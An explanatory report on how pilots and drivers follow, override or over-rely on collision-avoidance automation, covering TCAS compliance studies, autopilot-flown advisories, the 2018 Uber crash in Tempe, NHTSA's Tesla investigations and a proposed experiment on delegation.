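The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) helps airliners on converging paths avoid each other by advising pilots to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate their advice so that the aircraft do not both climb or both descend. Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the system works only if they act on its advice within seconds.

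### From traffic advisory to resolution advisory

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio equipment that reports an aircraft's altitude. It estimates how soon each one will reach its closest point. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for example, are 24 seconds from that point.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study from the European air traffic organisation, describes what the crew sees and hears during an alert. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory and marks the aircraft with a yellow circle on a display, so that the pilots can look for it and get ready to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. The circle becomes a red square, a voice calls out an instruction such as "Climb, climb", and the instruments show which vertical speeds to avoid. TCAS reassesses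 the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice.

International rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The advisory ranks above a controller's instructions but below warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground. Pilots must follow it even if they believe they can see the other aircraft. In the United States, however, crews may decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear, according to *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017).

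TCAS advisories are timed for a pilot who starts to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of gravitational acceleration. A climb or descend advisory usually calls for 1,500 feet per minute. Reaching that speed from level flight at 0.25 g takes 3.1 seconds, so the full response should take up to 8.1 seconds.

### What European radar recorded

Transponders also send resolution advisories to radar stations on the ground. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, used these messages to check how pilots responded during more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. An advisory occurred about once every 6,600 hours. Eight seconds after the first advisory, pilots had followed it in only 38% of cases. They had flown the other way or responded too weakly in 58%, and too strongly in 4%.

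These figures count an advisory as followed only if the aircraft reached the required vertical speed by the 8-second mark, whatever it was doing beforehand. This test is so strict that a pilot who responded exactly as the designers of TCAS assumed could fail it. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. After the assumed 5-second reaction and 3 seconds of slowing at 0.25 g, it is still climbing at about 660 feet per minute, which the test could class as flying the opposite way. Radar delays offset some of this strictness, because the 8-second mark could fall up to 11 seconds after the advisory appeared in the cockpit.

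*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) corrected the data slightly and repeated the strict test at later times, using only the advisories still active at those times.

| Advisory | Followed at 8 seconds | Followed at 12 seconds | Followed at 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 14% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 23% |
| Level off | 43% | 63% | 64% |
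| All | 38% | 55% | 58% |

Nearly all the improvement came from level-off advisories, which made up about two-thirds of the total. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet away. Many pilots probably did level off, but slowly. Extra time made much less difference for climb and descend advisories.

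Michalski and Drozdowski devised a second test, which allows pilots 5 seconds to react and then requires them to change vertical speed at 0.25 g. Pilots who change speed quickly enough pass, even if they have not yet reached the required speed. A response counts as opposite only if the pilot has moved further from what the advisory required. At 8 seconds, pilots had followed 55% of advisories by this test and flown 1% the opposite way, compared with 34% in the strict test. Most of the "opposite" responses in the strict test therefore came from pilots who had not started, or not finished, changing direction or levelling off.

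Strict scoring is only part of the explanation. In the second test, another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak, and in 9% of cases the aircraft showed no measurable response.

### What pilots say they did

EUROCONTROL also surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. Of the 1,321 who said how many resolution advisories they had received in the previous five years, 194 (15%) had been involved in at least one that the crew could not follow or did not follow precisely. The full study estimates that such cases made up about 11% of advisories (229 of at least 2,048). EUROCONTROL's one-page summary of the survey, *TCAS RA not followed*, gives the share of advisories as 15%, which is actually the share of pilots.

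Pilots in the survey described what they did, so their answers can be compared with the radar records. The last column below divides the 11% according to these 139 answers.

| Response | Radar, strict test | Radar, allowing for reaction time | Estimate from pilot survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| As required | 38% | 55% | 89% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 4% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% | 5% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | Under 1% |
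| Too strong | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Pilots did nothing or went the wrong way about as often in the survey as in the second radar test. The main difference was in weak responses, which were about eight times as common in the radar test. Pilots may not have known that they followed an advisory too gently, or may not have thought it worth reporting. Those who deliberately broke a rule may also have been reluctant to say so, although the survey was anonymous.

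Older figures vary for similar reasons. EUROCONTROL cites studies by IATA, the airline association, which found that pilots did not follow 1% of advisories in Europe and 4% worldwide, but these studies searched databases for key words instead of examining each event. In data collected in 2011, pilots of aircraft en route did not follow 35% of advisories. They flew at the wrong vertical speed after 21% of all advisories, did not react to 11% and flew in the opposite direction after 3%. These proportions are much closer to those in the second radar test.

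### Seeing the other aircraft

In the survey, 131 pilots gave a reason for not following an advisory. The most common reason, chosen by 59 of them (45%), was that the crew could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight. Another 20 said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 14 said they were too close to the ground. Only six said they did not trust the system.

Pilots who can see the other aircraft may have better information than TCAS provides. EUROCONTROL describes a regional jet that abandoned its landing because an Airbus A320 was still taking off from the runway. TCAS instructed the jet's crew to descend, which would have taken them close to the ground. They could see the A320 ahead, so they turned right instead and passed half a nautical mile behind it. This was a reasonable decision, and the rules allow pilots to put the safety of the aircraft first.

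Another crew used the same kind of information and came much closer to a collision. A business jet was descending to land when its TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The pilots had seen a small Cessna ahead and kept descending, not realising that it was descending too. The aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Climbing would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet. It is hard to see from a distance where an aircraft is going, and pilots can also mistake a different aircraft for the one that triggered the advisory.

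The survey's other findings are consistent with pilots ignoring advisories because they could see the other aircraft. About 46% of the unfollowed advisories were below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those that pilots followed, and other aircraft are easier to spot near airports, where closing speeds are lower. But visual contact does not explain most of the radar results. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots flew only 4 of 28 climb advisories as the strict test required, and 20 responses were too weak. Pilots who had decided to ignore TCAS would have had little reason to follow it partially.

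### Distrust, confusion and imprecise flying

Distrust may have influenced more pilots than the six who mentioned it. A pilot who thinks highly of TCAS may still trust their own eyes more, and would then tick "visual acquisition" on the survey. Their decision would come from self-confidence as much as from distrust.

Pilots can also distrust one kind of TCAS advice. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, a Boeing 777 was descending while a small business jet climbed towards it from below. The 777's crew received a TCAS instruction to descend through the jet's altitude, but this looked wrong on the display and they thought it was dangerous, so they levelled off. They also ignored a later instruction to descend faster. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and only 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. EUROCONTROL attributes the crew's decision to a lack of training.

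Pilots who distrusted TCAS altogether could switch it to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski found this mode on 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) over 14 days, counting only periods of at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet. They think most of these crews selected it by mistake, so crews seem to choose it deliberately only rarely, at least at higher altitudes.

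Some pilots have gone the wrong way because they misunderstood the instruction. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell them to climb or descend more slowly, but the phrase didn't specify whether to increase or reduce vertical speed. Many pilots increased it. The current version uses "Level off, level off" instead. Because the wording was at fault, even a pilot who trusted the system completely could have made the mistake.

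The weak responses look more like imprecise flying than rejection of the advice, since they were at least in the right direction. But some pilots were not just slow to respond. Of the 37 who had responded weakly to a climb advisory after 8 seconds and still had an active advisory at 12 seconds, 33 were still responding weakly. Pilots corrected their response more often after level-off advisories, with 35 of the 66 who had been slow to stop descending following the advice properly four seconds later. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots wait to level off until they reach their assigned altitude. Such a pilot is still following the original plan, perhaps because they expect it to keep them clear.

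Pilots were most likely to make no response at all when flying level. When TCAS issued an advisory to climb or descend, 24 of 38 pilots in level flight made no measurable response, compared with 39 of 232 who were already climbing or descending. Pilots may be reluctant to leave an altitude that a controller has assigned to them. But the level-flight group is small, and some of it may be military and similar flights, which often failed to respond to climb advisories.

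These results suggest that general distrust of TCAS explains few of the failures to follow its advisories. Pilots much more often respond too slowly or gently, which strict scoring does not distinguish from refusal. Pilots who deliberately refuse an advisory do so mainly because they prefer to rely on what they can see. However, radar cannot record motives, so a pilot who half trusts an advisory and makes a small change while looking out of the window would appear to have flown it imprecisely.

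### When following an advisory is inconvenient

Londner and Moss studied a much larger set of advisories, using 80,955 encounters recorded by radars near US airports between 2008 and 2016. They looked only at climb and descend advisories and used an easier test, which required the aircraft to reach 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots still complied only 56% of the time.

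Compliance depended heavily on what the advisory would disrupt. It was 29% when pilots had to switch between climbing and descending, 45% when both aircraft were approaching parallel runways, and 7% when both conditions applied. Following the advisories in this last group almost always meant abandoning a landing to climb, often because of an aircraft that the crew could see and that was staying on its own approach path.

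Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which about half of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Under the intervention rule, complying is still the better choice, because a needless climb of a few hundred feet does little harm compared with a collision. Pilots have a better case for staying on a parallel approach, because abandoning a landing is more disruptive and a clear view of the other aircraft makes danger less likely.

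An individual pilot's calculation also leaves out the other crew. If both aircraft have TCAS, the system chooses the other crew's advisory on the assumption that the pilot will comply. When one crew goes the wrong way, the current version of TCAS can reverse the other crew's advisory, but only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the aircraft are closest. The other crew then has to undo a manoeuvre it has just begun. In 84% of the European encounters, however, only one aircraft received an advisory.

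Average compliance can also misrepresent risk. Suppose that, if pilots never responded to advisories, one kind of encounter would cause 1 collision per 1,000 and another would cause 9. Pilots respond to 90% of advisories in the first kind and 50% in the second. If responding always prevents the collision, 1,000 encounters of each kind would lead to a total of 4.6 collisions. Using the average response rate of 70% for both would give only 3.

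Londner and Moss applied their model of pilot responses to nearly four million simulated encounters. The risk of a near collision was higher when the chance of a response varied with the situation than when every pilot had the average chance. Encounters in which pilots were less likely to respond also accounted for more of the risk. But the model was based on real encounters that were mostly safe. Pilots might respond more often when another aircraft is plainly about to hit them. If so, the simulated risk is too high.

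Separations recorded in Europe are consistent with a benefit from following TCAS advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski examined aircraft that passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. After a descend advisory, the average vertical gap was 393 feet for pilots who followed it and 250 feet for those who did not respond. After a climb advisory, the figures were 625 and 297 feet. Each average comes from only two to 17 aircraft, and the gaps would have differed somewhat even without TCAS.

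FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and controllers called the level of non-compliance alarming. The associations asked pilots always to follow advisories and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They also asked controllers not to make pilots hold a high vertical speed all the way to their assigned altitude unless necessary, which would prevent some needless level-off advisories.

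### Training pilots in a simulator

A simulator can record a pilot's response far more precisely than radar can. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, ran experiments with airline pilots in a simulator that had a full version of TCAS. A controller guided each aircraft through busy traffic into Dallas-Fort Worth, and the experimenters urged the pilots to use their best judgement.

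On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs. Measured compliance therefore depends heavily on whether a brief lapse counts as failure. The pilots also knew they were in an experiment, and being free to use their judgement may have made them more willing to depart from an advisory.

Changing the traffic display had no significant effect, but training did. Fleming and Pritchett (2013), in *Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS*, describe a programme that combined demonstrations with practice in realistic events. They evaluated it by comparing two experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result. *Training pilots for collision avoidance* reports that the training increased compliance when TCAS and air traffic control gave pilots conflicting information. This suggests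 that some pilots fail to comply because they don't know which source to follow, and that practice can help.

Routine training may leave out the most difficult cases. In EUROCONTROL's survey, only around 30% of pilots had trained for advisories to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude, like the one the 777's crew ignored. Of the pilots who had failed to follow an advisory, 58% said they knew in advance when a simulator session would include one, compared with 46% of those who had followed theirs. Training may work better when advisories come as a surprise, although airlines that surprise their pilots may also train them better in other ways.

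### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

If most pilots accept TCAS advisories but fly them badly, the aircraft could fly them instead. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes Auto-RA, a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot. When the autopilot is on, it carries out any advisory that calls for a change in vertical speed.

In the simulator experiments, Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. One possible reason is that pilots took over when they saw their aircraft heading towards the other one, as the 777's crew might have done. If so, automation would reduce noncompliance caused by imprecise flying, but not noncompliance caused by a pilot's belief that the advice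 is wrong.

Airbus already offers such a function. According to EUROCONTROL's 2017 study, it was available on all Airbus models except the A340. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft changes to the vertical speed that TCAS requires plus 200 feet per minute, which helps the crew check that it is responding. For a level-off advisory, it levels off. If the autopilot is off, the pilot can fly the advisory by following guidance on the instruments. Once the danger has passed, the function guides the aircraft back to its selected altitude.

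Ordinary TCAS relies on the pilot to fly its advisories, so a pilot who does nothing has rejected the advice. When the autopilot flies the advisory instead, the pilot has to intervene to reject it. This should eliminate many weak and late responses, but a mistaken advisory will also take effect unless someone stops it in time.

The European radar data do not show how well this works in service, because the comparison between manufacturers does not separate the Airbus aircraft that had the function from those that did not. Under the second test, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of advisories, and crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 followed 54%. Michalski and Drozdowski see no clear difference between the manufacturers.

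Airbus has also tried to prevent unnecessary advisories. After a traffic advisory, another function slows the aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its selected altitude, so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision with an aircraft at the next level. ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, is designed to reduce unnecessary advisories further. Its designers used a statistical model of how aircraft move to calculate which advice, if any, has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks in each situation. Fewer unnecessary advisories would give pilots less reason to doubt the genuine ones.

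### Taking control to avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes control without waiting for the pilot to accept advice. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could still pull up, the system rolls the wings level, puts the aircraft into a climb and then hands control back. This can save a pilot who cannot respond to a warning because they are disoriented or have passed out during a hard turn.

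Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a needless pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. The system's designers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so the system should act only when the pilot almost certainly will not.

This system can wait longer than a person, who needs time to react. Its automatic pull-up remains likely to succeed until shortly before the last possible moment, by which time an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. TCAS has to act earlier because it depends on a pilot's reaction and because other aircraft, unlike terrain, can change course.

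A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS might fly lower or pull up later than before, losing some of the safety that the system adds. Counting the aircraft it has saved cannot show whether this happens. If the system encouraged riskier flying, it would raise the count by saving aircraft that would not otherwise have been in danger. A better test would compare how low pilots fly and how often they crash on similar missions with and without the system.

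## Driver assistance on public roads: crash investigations, observation and surveys

Airlines train their pilots to follow TCAS, but drivers mostly learn what their car's automation can do by using it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that a new function sometimes arrives in a software update, explained only in written notes.

### Cars that need supervision and cars that do not

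The usual scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the person is still the driver, even if the car is steering and their feet are off the pedals. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may signal the person to take over. Levels 4 and 5 never require anyone to intervene. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems, while Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

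Level 2 systems are designed for a driver who watches the road and corrects mistakes, so turning one on is not over-delegation in itself. Drivers over-delegate when they also leave the watching to the system. Under the delegation rule, a machine worth using with supervision can become the wrong choice without it.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has nothing to supervise, so over-delegation means taking the ride when a human driver would have been safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. If that figure applied to a particular trip, a person would be safer driving only if they crashed less than a third as often as those drivers. Many people who refuse such a ride because they think it is dangerous are therefore probably under-delegating.

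The evidence for Level 2 systems is much less favourable. IIHS (2024) found little sign in crash records and insurance data that they prevent collisions. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years, so newer systems may do better. The safety record of driverless taxis is not a reason to look away from the road in a car that needs supervision.

### The death in Tempe

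Uber was developing a car to drive itself on mapped routes, with an operator on board to step in during tests. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

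| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
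| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The software never correctly predicted the woman's path because it discarded an object's past positions each time it reclassified the object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators sometimes encountered them.

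Uber added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It gave no alert during that second, in which the car travelled about 19 metres. If the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard even to make the crash less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene.

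She was a poor backup because she was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. This estimate seems cautious, because the car was 74 metres from the crash site when it left the bend and needed about 21 metres to stop, which would have left the driver about 2.7 seconds to react.

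The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the car. It also found that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video of the remaining operators. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

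The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is plausible because she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. But nobody measured her trust, and she may have watched the show out of boredom, without thinking about what the car could do. Either way, she failed to prevent the crash because she did not notice the woman in time, whereas some drivers on Volvo's test track crashed while looking at the road.

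### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

One crash can show how an intervention failed but not how often such failures happen. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The table gives the counts from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
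|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |

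NHTSA set aside the crashes in the last three rows, which make up 39% of the total, so 956 is a poor measure of how many crashes Autopilot caused.

The frontal crashes provide the best evidence that drivers intervened late. NHTSA estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of them, and the estimate was at least five seconds in 59 cases and less than two seconds in only eight. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. NHTSA also estimated that the driver in a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash should have been able to see a truck for at least seven seconds.

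Those percentages describe only the Autopilot users who crashed. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet a hazard that the car cannot handle, and 990 respond in time. If eight of the ten late drivers crash, along with two of the others, 80% of the crashes involve a late response, even though only 1% of the drivers responded late. NHTSA's data are good evidence that many of the crashes it investigated were avoidable, but they cannot show how often drivers fail to intervene, because they leave out drivers who avoided a crash.

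The 111 accidental cases fit neither error neatly. These drivers seem to have turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, and then failed to steer. They had taken back control without realising it. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds. Something similar happened to Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing that FSD was on, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. His car veered into oncoming traffic. Trust in FSD may have encouraged him to look away, but the system was off, so it could not have helped him however reliable it was.

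NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers with a permissive system. The drivers in the crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks. According to NHTSA, Autopilot's ease of use and degree of control encouraged greater confidence in it. NHTSA inferred this from the design and the crashes and did not measure how much individual drivers trusted Autopilot.

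### Crashes per mile

To find out whether a system makes driving safer, researchers need the number of crashes and miles driven with and without it on similar roads. NHTSA found that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. A damaged antenna or a lack of mobile signal could also stop a car from sending data.

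Even complete crash records could give a misleading comparison between Autopilot and manual driving. If people use Autopilot mainly on motorways and drive by hand in towns, the difference between the two crash rates partly reflects the difference between motorways and towns. The records also leave out crashes that drivers prevented by correcting the car. If a car makes ten mistakes that would each cause a crash and the driver corrects nine, the records contain one crash, and the car looks ten times as safe as it would be without supervision.

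Crashes that the machine prevents are just as hard to count, because they would not appear in a crash file. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and credits her car, perhaps rightly, with stopping her from hitting a pedestrian.

### Federal investigations by late 2026

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software. The update made reminders more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Kahn and colleagues report that NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 that covered this update.

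NHTSA has since investigated FSD's own errors. In October 2024 it began to examine about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars over traffic violations such as running red lights, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

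If a car usually brakes late but safely at red lights, its driver can't tell that it is going to run one until it has passed the usual braking point. Stepping in earlier would mean overriding the car at many lights where it would have stopped.

NHTSA's newest Tesla files concern cars without drivers. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA is auditing how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The audit began on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put a few Cybercabs into commercial service as taxis in Austin, Texas. They have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over in the usual way. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, and the agency has not yet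 decided whether to grant the petition.

Fatal crashes also continue in cars that drivers must supervise. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal US crashes from federal records in November. The records are partly redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn about whether the driver could have intervened. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, has also raised concern in the US.

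### How drivers change over a month

Studies of ordinary driving avoid some problems of crash files because they include drivers who never crash. For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Cameras recorded them for a month, during which they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

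At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by checking whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light. If the driver still did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
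|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers responded better to the reminders over time, but they also triggered them more readily. Around the time of a first reminder, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers also looked away and did other things more. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, so the fall in escalated warnings, on its own, could be misread as a sign that they had become more attentive.

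Drivers may have learned this from the reminders. Someone who gets a reminder while already holding the wheel learns that the car requires a nudge. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders, so most were false alarms about their hands. By the fourth week, the figure was 43%.

The study had only 14 drivers, so a few people could strongly affect the counts of rarer events. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts may mostly reflect what that person learned. The video analysis covered only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after them, so it cannot show how attentive drivers were for the rest of each trip. About a third of the first reminders also had no usable data on where drivers were looking.

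In a companion IIHS study, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 people each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the car's Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. In two of the three groups, these distractions became more common in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

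IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* had reported a similar loss of focus. But drivers choose when to turn on the assistance, and some may turn it on because they want to answer a message. Some of the extra distraction may therefore be a reason drivers hand over control rather than a result of doing so. The third group also had different software and consisted of people who drove a lot on highways, so it is unclear whether either difference explains its steady level of distraction.

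Even a month may be too short for drivers to experience many serious failures. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests new car technology, told reporters that FSD might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake. At 30 miles a day, that is one mistake every two to five weeks, during which a driver could learn that nothing happens when they look away.

### What owners and specialists think

Whether drivers step in may also depend on how the car reacts when they do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports on a survey of owners, some with systems that switch off when the driver steers and others with systems that let the driver make small corrections. Owners whose systems switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial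 Automation* reports that, among the 1,260 owners, those whose systems allow corrections were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in the most stressful scenarios.

The intervention rule could explain the gap, because a needless correction is more inconvenient for the driver if it switches the system off. But the owners were describing what they would do. They had also chosen their own cars, so differences between the people who buy each brand could account for some of the gap.

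Lockouts seem to be common among owners too. In an older IIHS survey reported by CBT News, about 40% of people who used Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. In the month-long Tesla study, the system locked out four of the 14 drivers.

In July 2026, Economist Enterprise surveyed specialists rather than owners, questioning over 1,000 people who work in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology in ten countries. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that 30% chose misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do. The survey measured opinions rather than crashes, and the Italian brake maker Brembo, which paid for it, has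 a commercial interest in how people think about car safety.

### Switching safety features off

Automatic emergency braking is now so widespread that many owners get it without asking for it. In December 2026 IIHS announced that carmakers had met the last target of a voluntary pledge to fit it, which covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. For owners who didn't ask for the feature, under-delegation means switching it off rather than not buying it.

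Turning off a feature is a mistake only if the feature would have helped. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research that automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings prevent certain kinds of crashes, so an owner who turns these off probably gives up some safety. Someone who turns off Autopilot and drives attentively may lose only convenience, because there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

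Needless braking gives owners a reason to switch off a useful feature. Suppose that a collision is a loss of 100 units, a needless brake is a loss of 0.5, and automatic braking prevents one collision a year for every 100 cars. The system then prevents an average loss of 1 unit per owner each year, so it is worth keeping on unless it brakes needlessly more than twice a year. But 99 of the 100 owners will have no collision prevented that year. If their cars brake needlessly even once, they will have experienced only the system's drawback, which gives them a reason to turn off a system that they should keep.

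Tesla owners complained to NHTSA that their cars suddenly slowed at higher speeds when nothing was in the lane ahead. NHTSA closed its investigation because the problem had appeared to pose little danger to drivers, but noted that this did not rule out a safety defect. Even if such braking rarely causes a crash, it can be unpleasant enough to make someone stop using the system.

Crash files are a poor way to count how many owners switch features off. They include a car with automatic braking disabled only if it crashes, and a driver who disabled it may also drive more or take more risks than one who did not. Inspecting the settings of ordinary parked cars would give a fairer sample, but only the owners could explain why a feature was off. Some may distrust it, some may find the noise annoying, and some may have turned it off by accident.

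Uber's test car shows how much disabling a safety feature can matter, and that people may do it for reasons other than distrust. The Volvo came with automatic braking that could detect pedestrians, but the braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

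## Designing a collision-avoidance experiment on delegation and intervention

Crash records leave out the drivers who stepped in successfully, and most simulator studies end every drive with a failure. Neither shows how often people keep control when the machine would have done better. An experiment can count both this error and the opposite one, relying on the machine when the person would have done better, if the experimenter knows how well each person steers, how well the machine steers, and what the machine would have done whenever someone overrode it. This section proposes a protocol for such an experiment.

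The experiment builds on earlier work with computer games. In *Designing an Automated Agent to Encourage Human Reliance*, Garnick, Bindewald and Rusnock (2017) described a software agent that helps the player of a game called Space Navigator by detecting and avoiding collisions in real time. They made it because reliance on automation is hard to test in systems where a failure could kill someone. A companion paper, *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams* by Boubin, Rusnock and Bindewald, measures trust through players' behavior. To study delegation as well, an experimenter has to add a separate choice about who is in control.

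### One crossing, two decisions

Each participant supervises a simulated survey boat as it crosses a busy channel, which takes about 20 seconds. Before each crossing, the participant presses one key to let the boat steer itself or another to steer it with the joystick. During the crossing, they can reverse that choice by taking over with the joystick or handing control to the boat.

Participants earn 50 points for a safe crossing and lose 50 for a collision. They lose 2 points for effort if they choose to steer by hand at the start. If they take over from a machine that would have crossed safely, they lose a delay penalty of 5 points in some blocks of crossings and 45 in others.

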